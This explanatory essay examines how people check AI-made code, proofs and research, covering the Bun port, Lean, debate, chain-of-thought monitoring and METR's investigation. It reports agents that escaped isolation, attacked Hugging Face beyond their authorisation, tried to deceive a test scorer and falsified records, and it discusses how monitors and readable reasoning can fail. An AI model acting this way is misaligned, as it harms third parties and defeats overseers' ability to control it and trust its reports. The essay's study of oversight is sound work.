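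Later releases don't show how many faults came from the translation, so the 19 known faults are a minimum. *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) fixes 202 issues, but a fix doesn't show when the fault began. The notes for version 1.4.2 trace two new faults to 1.4.1, which came out after the port.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, asks why anyone should trust these tests to approve a million unreviewed lines when they had let so many bugs through in the Zig version. Kelley has a stake in the dispute, since his language lost a prominent user, but Sumner's own figures support the objection. The Rust version fixes 128 bugs that are still in the last Zig version, which had presumably passed the same tests.

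Kelley is right that passing these tests could not show that Bun was free of bugs, but Sumner was asking a narrower question, whether the new version did what the old one did. Running the old program would show what the new one should do on any input, including inputs that no test covered, and the AI reviewers could compare the two line by line. The Rust compiler also ruled out some of the old faults. Together these checks are much better evidence than the tests alone, though at least 19 faults still got through.

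Few projects have this much to check against. The engineer at the online shop has no earlier program that handles dropped connections correctly, and her agent may have written the tests along with the code. If the agent wrongly assumed that a refund either happens completely or not at all, it would probably make the same assumption in its tests, and they would pass. Tests are better evidence when someone wrote them before the code existed and for another reason, as Bun's developers did.

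### Reviewers with the same blind spot

The reviewing copies of Claude saw each change but none of the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. One caught code that released memory another component was still going to use. The code had compiled and looked plausible. Sumner says the reviewers caught many such bugs, but he doesn't report how many they missed, so a catch rate can't be calculated from his account.

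Even if we knew each reviewer's catch rate, we couldn't tell how many faults two reviewers would both miss. If a code base has 1,000 faults and each of two AI reviewers misses 10% of them, both could miss anywhere from 0 to 100 of the same faults, depending on how much their misses overlap.

| | First reviewer misses | Second reviewer misses, out of those | Share that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
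| Their errors are independent | 100 | 10 | 1% |
| The second misses half of what the first misses | 100 | 50 | 5% |

A team that tested each reviewer separately would see the same 10% in both cases, although the pair in the second row lets through five times as many faults as the pair in the first. Adding more copies may not help much. If the 50 shared faults are of a kind the model cannot recognise, a tenth copy will approve them just as the second did.

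Human programmers share errors as well. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, people separately wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared over 350 AI models and found a similar pattern. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had made them.

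This figure describes which wrong answer the models chose when both were wrong. The shop needs to know how often both reviewers miss the same fault, so the figure doesn't apply directly to code review. Still, it makes independent errors a poor default assumption, even for a team that buys its two reviewers from different companies.

At Bun, the author and the reviewers were all copies of the same model. The reviewers did not see the author's reasoning, so it could not mislead them into the same mistake. This removed one source of shared error, but any errors that all the copies had learned in training remained. The most common fault in the port was code that looked the same but behaved differently, and people would tend to miss this when reading the two versions side by side.

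A different kind of check may therefore be worth more than another reader. After the merge, the Bun team began fuzzing every parser, the parts of Bun that read files and code. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs and detects failures. It ran the parsers 100 billion times, which led to around 15 proposed fixes that people then reviewed. Because a fuzzer runs code instead of reading it, the results don't depend on how convincing the code looks. But it can miss a program that does the wrong thing without visibly failing.

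Bun's audit of unsafe code used a second opinion more carefully. Two AI classifiers judged the same pieces of code independently, and a third step settled their disagreements. The audit advises readers to trust its figures less where agreement was low. This is good advice, but high agreement between two similar models is weaker evidence than it appears, because both may have made the same mistake.

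### Critique and debate

People can often confirm a fault that they would not have found on their own, as the engineer could when an AI reviewer reported failed refunds. Researchers hope to use this to let a person, or a weaker AI system, check a stronger AI system.

In assisted critique, an AI system proposes faults and a person decides whether they are real. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), by McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, tested a model trained to criticise code. The model caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review the code, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. Models have become much better at code since then, so the numbers are out of date, but it still makes sense to have the model search for faults so that the person only has to check specific claims.

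The method works less well when the critic finds nothing, because the engineer has no specific complaint to test. She can judge a report of "no problems found" only by the critic's track record, which raises the same questions about reliance that she had with the agent.

In debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either chooses between them. Debate depends on false answers being harder to defend than true ones when a capable opponent is looking for weak points. If one system says the refund code is safe, the other wins by naming a case in which it fails, and the judge only has to examine that case.

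*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan and colleagues, tested whether debate helps judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 60% of the time without debate and 88% with it. Weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues also found that debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When the debaters had no such extra information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

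Code review resembles both situations. The engineer can see all 400 lines but doesn't have time to read them, so a debater who quotes the right line helps her much as quoting the story helps the judge in the story experiment. But if she wouldn't understand the line even after reading it, that experiment is a poor guide. Judging a difficult proof is probably closer to this second situation.

A dishonest debater might also hide one false step in an argument so long that its opponent cannot find the mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a form of debate in which, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win using little more computation than a dishonest one. This is a mathematical result about ideal debaters, and no one has yet shown that real models behave that way. No form of debate helps with a fault that both debaters overlook, because neither will point it out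 to the judge.

### What Lean checks

Formal verification avoids many of these difficulties because it doesn't rely on anyone noticing a mistake. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant, a tool for writing mathematics so exactly that a computer can check it. An author states a theorem and supplies a proof, which Lean reduces to elementary steps. Each step must follow by fixed rules from a definition, an axiom or an earlier result. A relatively small program, the kernel, checks the steps and rejects the proof if any of them fails.

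Lean's kernel applies the same rules to every step of a proof, however long the proof is and whether a person or a language model wrote it. The kernel could have a bug, but its code is small enough for experts to study closely, and all Lean users depend on it. Authors can also leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a proof. Lean then warns that the proof is incomplete, so people who receive a machine-written proof check that no "sorry" remains and that the author hasn't added axioms.

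A proof about a program covers every case in its statement, so a proof about the refund code can cover all possible amounts, while a hundred tests try only a hundred. Proofs can also let people divide the work. In *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, Hartnett describes how mathematicians can break a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and reassemble them, confident that every piece is correct.

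The main obstacle used to be the labour of writing proofs in this form, which AI has quickly reduced. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, helps run a project moving long numerical calculations in number theory into Lean. According to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026), he reported in June that AI was finishing almost every task he set within hours. Only weeks earlier, volunteers who knew both number theory and Lean had needed weeks for such tasks.

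### A true statement about the wrong thing

Lean does not check whether a statement means what its author intended. Suppose the shop wants a proof that its refunds always balance, and somebody writes the requirement as "payments minus refunds equals zero". The amounts are whole numbers of pence, so the author uses Lean's natural numbers, which start at zero. Lean defines subtraction on these numbers to give zero whenever the result would otherwise be negative, so the requirement is also met when refunds exceed payments.

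| Customer paid | Shop refunded | Ordinary subtraction | Lean's natural numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 500 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 | −1,000 | 0 |

In the last row, the shop has given away £10 and the statement still holds. If a program regularly refunds too much, an agent could still write a valid proof that its refunds balance. Checking the proof would not reveal the problem, but someone who knows both the shop's business and Lean's conventions would notice it in the one-line statement.

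Assumptions can fail in a similar way. A proof that nobody pays twice might assume that each purchase keeps one order number, when in practice a customer who reconnects gets a new one. If two assumptions contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of anything from them. A proof about the shop's code also doesn't cover the payment company's software unless somebody has described it in the statement.

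The reviewer still has to read something, but usually much less. She can skip a proof of 10,000 lines if she understands the statement, the definitions it uses and the assumptions. This saves substantial reading in mathematics, where a theorem is often far shorter than its proof. It may save little for ordinary software, because a full specification of a payment system might be nearly as complicated as the code.

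### Ten open problems

In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which claims that each of its ten results either solves a long-standing open problem or makes substantial progress on one. Quartz (2026) reports that the manuscript runs to 249 pages and that the Lean proofs released with it contain no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

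According to OpenAI's account, which Zvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an internal version of Astra found the solutions using computation that would have cost roughly $2,000 at an earlier model's prices. People used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* presented attempts at ten research problems and cautioned that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Lean reduces the review needed for the August results, because an expert who accepts the formal statements no longer has to check every step of the arguments. But the same model found the arguments and translated them into Lean, so she should confirm that each formal theorem states the open problem and not an easier one that resembles it. She would also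 want to know that the manuscript gives the same argument as the Lean proof, because people will learn from the manuscript.

Some mathematicians don't accept Lean code as an answer. Karagila (2026), who had criticised an earlier OpenAI preprint on a question in set theory, wrote that he had not read the Lean proof ChatGPT generated and did not intend to. Some readers thought this was a reason to disregard his criticism. That would be reasonable if he were disputing a step in the proof, which Lean can settle, but the Lean code has no bearing on a complaint about what the theorem adds or how well the paper explains it.

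### Proof without understanding

Philosophers had a version of this argument long before language models. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring countries match. They reduced the problem to more than a thousand configurations and used a computer to check them, because the calculations were too long to do by hand.

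In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the four-color theorem, which was proved with a computer, changes what counts as a proof. He held that mathematicians can ordinarily survey a proof, meaning they can go through it and see for themselves that the conclusion follows. Nobody could survey the computer's part of this proof, so mathematicians who accept the theorem are trusting a machine. Their reasons are empirical, like a physicist's reasons for trusting an instrument.

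One reply is that mathematicians already rely on one another's long proofs, much as Hardwig's physicists relied on their colleagues, and that tired readers make mistakes computers don't. Formal proof also reduces what mathematicians have to trust. In 2005, Georges Gonthier finished a machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, so doubters could focus on the theorem's statement and a small proof checker instead of Appel and Haken's special-purpose programs. Tymoczko was still right that the remaining trust is empirical, but that seems a weak reason to doubt the theorem today.

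In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston wrote that Appel and Haken's computer proof of the four color theorem was controversial because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and the computation did not help them. He thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem. Collas (2026) quotes his summary of what mathematicians do: "What we are producing is human understanding." Collas thinks this view makes researchers cautious about new tools.

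Thurston's explanation fits AI-written proofs better than Tymoczko's. More reliable checking almost completely resolves Tymoczko's worry but does not address Thurston's, since Lean can verify a proof without any mathematician having learned why the theorem holds. In a November 2025 discussion on Lean Zulip, Tao cited Thurston's essay and said mathematical work normally yields two kinds of valuable output. He was responding to a proposal for ensuring that contributions still provide both when the traditional way of producing the second is missing.

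In *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, a talk preserved in an unofficial transcript, Tao says that people trying to solve a problem also record where they got stuck, cite earlier work and learn from what failed. Nobody needed to state these other goals because people met them anyway. An AI system can now solve the problem without meeting them. Tao's example is a proof that passes Lean's checks but uses ideas from papers without citing them, so readers can't trace those ideas to their source.

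This is a fair description of a risk, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. An AI system could write a well-cited and instructive proof if people asked for one and checked that they got it. Lean's approval doesn't show whether a proof has these qualities.

### Uses of a correct result

A result that nobody has absorbed can be good enough for people who need only its statement. Many of the number-theory estimates in Tao's Lean project are like this. A researcher who needs an upper bound on some quantity can use it in her own proof and may lose very little by never seeing the calculation. Knowing that a conjecture is false also saves others from trying to prove it.

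Such a result can also be the start of understanding. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI says other researchers have already built on the disproof, though this is the company's own assessment. The general point is plausible, because it is easier to study an argument known to be correct than to search for one that may not exist.

Once AI has solved an open problem, the problem no longer attracts the same effort. In September 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Tao's warning that AI is irreversibly using up good open problems. Tao says even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a rush to finish it with AI before the original project has reached its full potential. He fears that researchers will stop sharing promising ideas. Mathematicians want more than answers. Many open problems are valuable because of the methods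 people invent while failing to solve them, and a correct proof that nobody studies provides none of those methods.

People can often leave a correct program unread while they want it to keep doing the same thing. Liu (2026) doubts that Bun's code can stay unread for long. Two days after the merge, he imagined an engineer facing a strange fault in the middle of the night six months later, in a system that nobody had ever truly understood. Sumner answers that anyone who understands the Zig code also understands the translation, because Claude kept its structure and often its comments.

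For now, Sumner is probably right. In Naur's terms, the Bun team has kept its theory of the program, because the design is the same and the people who know it still work there. But the team plans to rework the code gradually into a more typical Rust style. If agents do that work and nobody studies the changes, the developers' knowledge of the old design will become less useful for finding faults in the new one.

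The shop's engineer has no older design she could use instead. Better tests or a formal proof could give her good reason to use her payment code in its current form. But once the shop adds its second payment company, somebody will have to learn how the code works, or write a new specification and check an agent's changes against it.

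## What developers still know when AI systems help build AI systems

The companies that make AI systems use their current models to write the programs that train new ones and, increasingly, to run experiments and test the results. If the people in charge misunderstand some of that work, their mistake can end up in a model that helps build its successor.

### From training code to the next model

Suppose a researcher at an AI company wants a model to be more honest about its work, because it sometimes claims that tests passed when it never ran them. She asks an AI agent whether a new set of training examples would help. The agent writes the training code and trains one version of the model with the examples and one without. It also writes an evaluation, a test that gives each version 1,000 tasks and counts the false claims. The agent reports in a one-page summary that false claims fell from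 8% to 3%. The researcher recommends using the examples, her managers agree, and the company trains its next model on the examples.

| Link in the chain | What she would know from doing the work | What she has instead |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Exactly how the two versions differ | A description of the difference |
| Experiments | Which runs failed, and which she left out | The runs that the summary mentions |
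| Evaluation | What counts as a false claim, and which cases were doubtful | Two percentages |
| Summary | How sure she is of each statement | How sure the text sounds |

The developer still makes the decision, and she may reason about it well, but all her facts are second-hand. That is normal in research, as Hardwig's example of 99 physicists shows, although each part of the physicists' work had been seen by someone on the team. Here, perhaps nobody has seen the work, and her managers are relying on someone who relied on a summary.

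Suppose the evaluation counts a claim only if the answer contains the words "all tests passed", and the new examples have taught the model to write "everything works" instead. Of the 1,000 answers, 30 contain the phrase and 50 make the same false claim in other words, so the true rate is still 8%. The summary accurately reports what the evaluation counted. The researcher could catch the fault by reading 100 of the answers herself. She should find about eight false claims, while the summary implies three. If she doesn't catch it, the agents working on the next model may reuse the evaluation, because by then the company trusts it.

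### What the companies report

AI companies produce and publish their own figures on how much of the work AI does, which is easier to measure than how much their staff understand.

| Company and date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2026 | 50% | New code that AI generated |
| Anthropic, before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged lines of code that Claude wrote |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Merged lines of code that Claude wrote |
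| Anthropic, February 2026 | Under 1% | AI research and development that Claude "leads" |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% | AI research and development that Claude "leads" |

Google's figure comes from its parent company, Alphabet, which may count code differently from Anthropic, so the table can't show which company relies on AI more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, counts the lines merged into production that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code. People did not necessarily write the lines not attributed to Claude by hand, since some come from other automatic tools.

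A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. But quantity matters for how much of the code people know. Someone who used to have just enough time to read everything she merged would now have time to read an eighth of it. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge.

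In September, Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, developed by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives a slightly different starting point, 1% in March, for the rise in Claude-led work to 26%.

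The index measures who does the work, but it is weak evidence of what the supervisor understands, since a supervisor may look through the raw data or read only the summary. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, using internal records such as Slack messages. Those models might overrate or underrate Claude's part in a project. If the same model rated both months in the same way, the rise is more reliable than the exact level.

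Some of Anthropic's other measures have the same weakness, so even the company's knowledge of how much it delegates is partly second-hand. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, but another copy of Claude decided which sessions had succeeded. When Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its best model as they would without AI. The company expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has found it hard to get well-calibrated answers from similar surveys. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) raises this problem about an earlier Anthropic report.

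The staff remarks Anthropic quotes are anecdotes, but they are more informative about understanding. One employee had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." A third missed the small favours colleagues used to ask of one another, which had each created a little mutual awareness. This last remark fits Storey's account of cognitive debt. Anthropic chose the quotations, so they don't establish how common such experiences are, though a company has little reason to invent unflattering ones.

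### Two papers that the experts rejected

These figures don't measure whether the people who receive AI-made research can judge it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither paper was public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

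One question was whether developers can separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers set during training. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate because the data have changed. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own use of AI, additional computing power for experiments and full access to the web.

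The agents handled the engineering well. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing setups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. The experts still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6.

| What the agent's paper presented | What the expert saw |
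|---|---|
| Several signals from inside the model gave no useful warning, so no such signal can | A few failed attempts can't support a claim about all possible signals |
| A recommended alarm that does not use the model's inner workings | Earlier researchers had already published essentially the same method |
| A trait score based on how many words typical of the trait the model used | Training on text full of those words could raise the score by itself |
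| A failed attempt to produce harmful behaviour | Such behaviour is hard to produce at all, and the small home-made training sets probably explain the failure |

The faulty trait score is a real case similar to the invented evaluation that searched for "all tests passed". In both cases, a reader who sees only the score may overestimate how well the training worked.

Some of what the experts knew was not in the papers. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the alarm paper, had found in his own research that the signals the agent tried don't work, so he could accept the agent's observations but reject its conclusion. David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, said it missed the point of his team's research, which was partly to give developers a way to design future personas.

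A careful reader could see other faults, and AI reviewers found many of them. One reviewer asked how a fixed list of words could measure verbosity rather than topic. But the experts' main advantage was knowing which faults mattered. The AI reviews listed fatal faults alongside many trivial ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed better data or a new approach.

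A manager who read only the agents' final reports would have struggled to tell how bad the papers were. Both reports cited the most lenient outside AI reviewing tool's favourable verdict on an early draft. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but it mostly returned "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. These results also don't show that AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well.

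Dishonesty does not seem to have been the main problem. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to win a good score by hiding or misrepresenting results. The agent in charge caught all five cases in which a helper agent invented or misreported something. Both papers also stated their limitations at length, but even honest caveats can leave readers unable to tell which one should change their minds. Africa thought the hedging in his paper was so heavy that it often obscured what the agent had done.

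The evidence comes from only two papers. Their reviewers were co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. A second run on the alarm question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways. Stronger models have come out since, so the scores may soon be out of date.

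Agents have done much better when people gave them a clear measure of success. Anthropic had a team of agents study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is a problem in AI safety. Two researchers had spent a week closing about 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance, and the agents closed 97%. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Much of AI development may consist of measurable problems like this one. If so, agents' failures at open-ended problems matter less for the speed of progress.

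It matters more for oversight. Nguyen and Africa could judge the papers in detail because they and their colleagues had spent months on the same questions. If a company gives a new question to agents first, nobody will have that experience when the answer arrives. The researcher with the honesty experiment would have to judge the result using what she learned on earlier projects, which she may also have delegated.

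### Why written reasoning helps an overseer

A developer who can't repeat the work can still examine how an AI system did it. Monitorability is how well an overseer can predict or detect a system's behaviour from its reasoning, actions or records. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act. Researchers call this text a chain of thought.

The text a model writes while working on a long problem is useful because the model can use it as notes that later steps depend on. The text may therefore reveal a plan before the model carries it out. It can also explain an action that looks innocent on its own. If an agent deletes a file, it could be doing routine tidying or trying to remove evidence, and its notes may make clear which.

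But the notes may not faithfully describe what produced the behaviour. A model can do part of its reasoning in its internal activations without writing it down, or write a justification for an answer it would have given anyway. Training can make this worse if developers reward reasoning that looks harmless, because a model may learn to write such reasoning without changing its behaviour. An explicit plan to do something forbidden is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but its absence is weaker evidence that there is none.

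An incident in July 2026 shows both the value and the limits of written reasoning. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws and had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

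Readable reasoning does little to prevent harm unless someone reads it in time and acts on it. The agents often wrote openly that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." They also wrote at length about deceiving the scorer. Anyone reading at the time could have seen that something was badly wrong, but the attack continued until Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their chains of thought, which may help explain why the agents were so open, though METR is not sure of the reason.

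The AI systems that searched the agents' notes for METR found few mentions of hiding from people. The agents may rarely have tried to hide, but they may also have left such plans out of their notes, or the searches may have missed them. METR says the searches cannot rule out stronger examples.

At a large AI company, people can read only a tiny part of this material. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and that month blocked more than 21,000 of over a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

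People therefore see about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. If the automatic review ranks them well, 50 transcripts may be enough to catch the most serious cases. The published figures don't show how often the review ranks a serious case too low or how often both monitors miss one. Someone could estimate the second rate by reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, as the researcher could by reading 100 raw answers.

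### How investigators read 70,000 messages

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was an attempt to read such records. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They had access to over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

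Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the words and pieces of words that models process). Even if each had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 English words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and 65,000 hours to read them all. Three people reading around the clock for six days would have 432 hours.

The investigators therefore had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, often with helpers that the agents managed themselves. The agents searched for patterns and picked out short passages for the investigators to inspect. They searched every transcript for some questions and a sample of 10 to 30 for others. The work used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

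They first checked whether the records were complete. On their first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They asked for more and received a much broader set on the third visit. To test its coverage, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board, though they could see only a little over 90% because of gaps in the transcripts. Sampling was a good choice because tracing 100 messages takes far less reading than going through 1,300 transcripts.

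Checking the AI's analysis was harder. METR says that the messages made little sense without a lot of context, and that the analysis agents' reports were long and hard to follow and often omitted the most important findings. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a graph, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

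A subtler error concerned an attacking agent that had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to look again, it suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, partly because the other attacking agents had approved it. A reader of either report would have learned roughly what happened but misjudged it.

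The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze an attack in which copies of the same model had made up about 5% of the agents. They did not catch it lying in its analysis, but are not confident they would have noticed if it had. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified some of the recorded actions or results. All the cases METR found were obvious, small tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to find.

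METR therefore presents its answers as preliminary. It does not know why a large number of agents stopped early on July 12, and it expects its analysis to contain errors it has not caught. It could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. The agreed scope did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a thorough inquiry would need access to the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to search the training data; the investigators had much of this, but not all.

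The investigation was still worth doing. METR says similar work would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI, and the main facts do not depend on one agent's summary. The number of messages, for example, comes from the message board itself. The doubts are greatest about motives and things the searches did not find. Auditors and lawyers who use AI to search a company's emails will probably face similar doubts, even though people wrote the emails.

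### What people still decide

People still direct much of the work, so these cases could give too bleak a picture. Anthropic reports that Claude does not work fully autonomously in any part of the research the company measured. People choose which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach, and Anthropic says they are still better than Claude at making these choices.

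In one test, the company looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. Its best model in April 2026 suggested a better next step 64% of the time, as judged by another copy of Claude. At 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

Developers also don't need first-hand knowledge of everything. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The company can confirm the reduction by counting the errors, so nobody has to read every fix or rely on a summary. That count doesn't show whether the fixes caused other problems.

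Setting priorities protects people less when they have no such count. The researcher who believes that false claims fell to 3% will probably decide that honesty needs less attention. She sets that priority herself, but bases it on a faulty evaluation. Reading 100 answers would take her an afternoon and would inform her decision better than studying all the training code.

AI can also leave better records than people do. A colleague who chose a setting two years ago may have left the company or forgotten why. If an agent chose it, the transcript may still record the choice, and another AI system can find it in minutes. This could make some knowledge easier to recover than it was when people did all the work, but a person still has to understand what the search returns. METR's investigators kept finding the word "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages and at first took it for a stage of some project.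 They learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

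## Teaching people what an AI system knows

METR's investigators needed only one fact to understand the word "PHASEONE". Some knowledge that only a machine has is harder to teach, because people lack the concept as well as the fact. Researchers have tried to teach it by extracting concepts from a model, by having the model explain itself in conversation, and by training models to write answers that people can check more easily. The clearest results come from chess and Go.

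### Four grandmasters and thirteen concepts

Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task and can be passed from one player to another. They assume that AlphaZero stores each concept as a direction in its activations, the numbers its network computes when it evaluates a position. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many continuations and picking the most promising. If it picked a line of play because of some concept, that concept should be more strongly present in the chosen line than in the rejected ones.

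For each concept, the researchers therefore looked for a list of weights v, one for each unit in a layer of the network, such that

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

at every step t. Here z⁺ stands for the activations along the chosen line and z⁻ for those along a rejected one. Suppose a layer had only three units, which read (2, 5, 1) on the chosen line and (2, 1, 1) on the rejected one. Only the second unit differs, so a sensible answer puts all the weight there. The method favours such answers by keeping the total weight small, though it has to rule out the trivial answer in which every weight is zero.

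Real layers have up to 16,384 units, and the search returned many candidates that represented familiar ideas or fitted only a single position. The researchers had already tried to avoid familiar ideas by using positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then tried to teach each candidate concept to an early, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating it. They trained this version on some of those positions, tested it on others, and compared it with one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.

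To check that the remaining concepts were new to people, the researchers tried to rebuild each one from patterns in AlphaZero's games and then from patterns in human games. They dropped the 27.1% for which AlphaZero's patterns did not consistently work better than the human ones. At these rates, 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took the pupil's place. Each tried to solve puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

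| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. According to Kim, coaches can spend weeks, months or sometimes years teaching players of this standard one new thing, so the gain is remarkable if it is real. But unlike the AI pupils, the grandmasters had no comparison group. Their scores may have risen because the second set of puzzles was easier, or because seeing AlphaZero's moves encouraged them to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and call the result a proof of concept. A second group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero moves would have helped to test both explanations.

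In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, so that Black would chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. A grandmaster who at first solved none of the four puzzles for this concept solved two of four afterwards.

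Chess players already know how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen. The new idea was to combine the two in such a position. Schut and colleagues warn that their description may not capture the whole concept. A player can win games with an idea that nobody can fully state, but an engineer who has to justify a design to the finance team needs to be able to state the idea behind it.

### What Go players learned after AlphaGo

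There is far more data on Go, though no controlled experiment. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020. It used Leela Zero, a strong Go program, to estimate how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the program's preferred move. The average loss was 3.52 percentage points.

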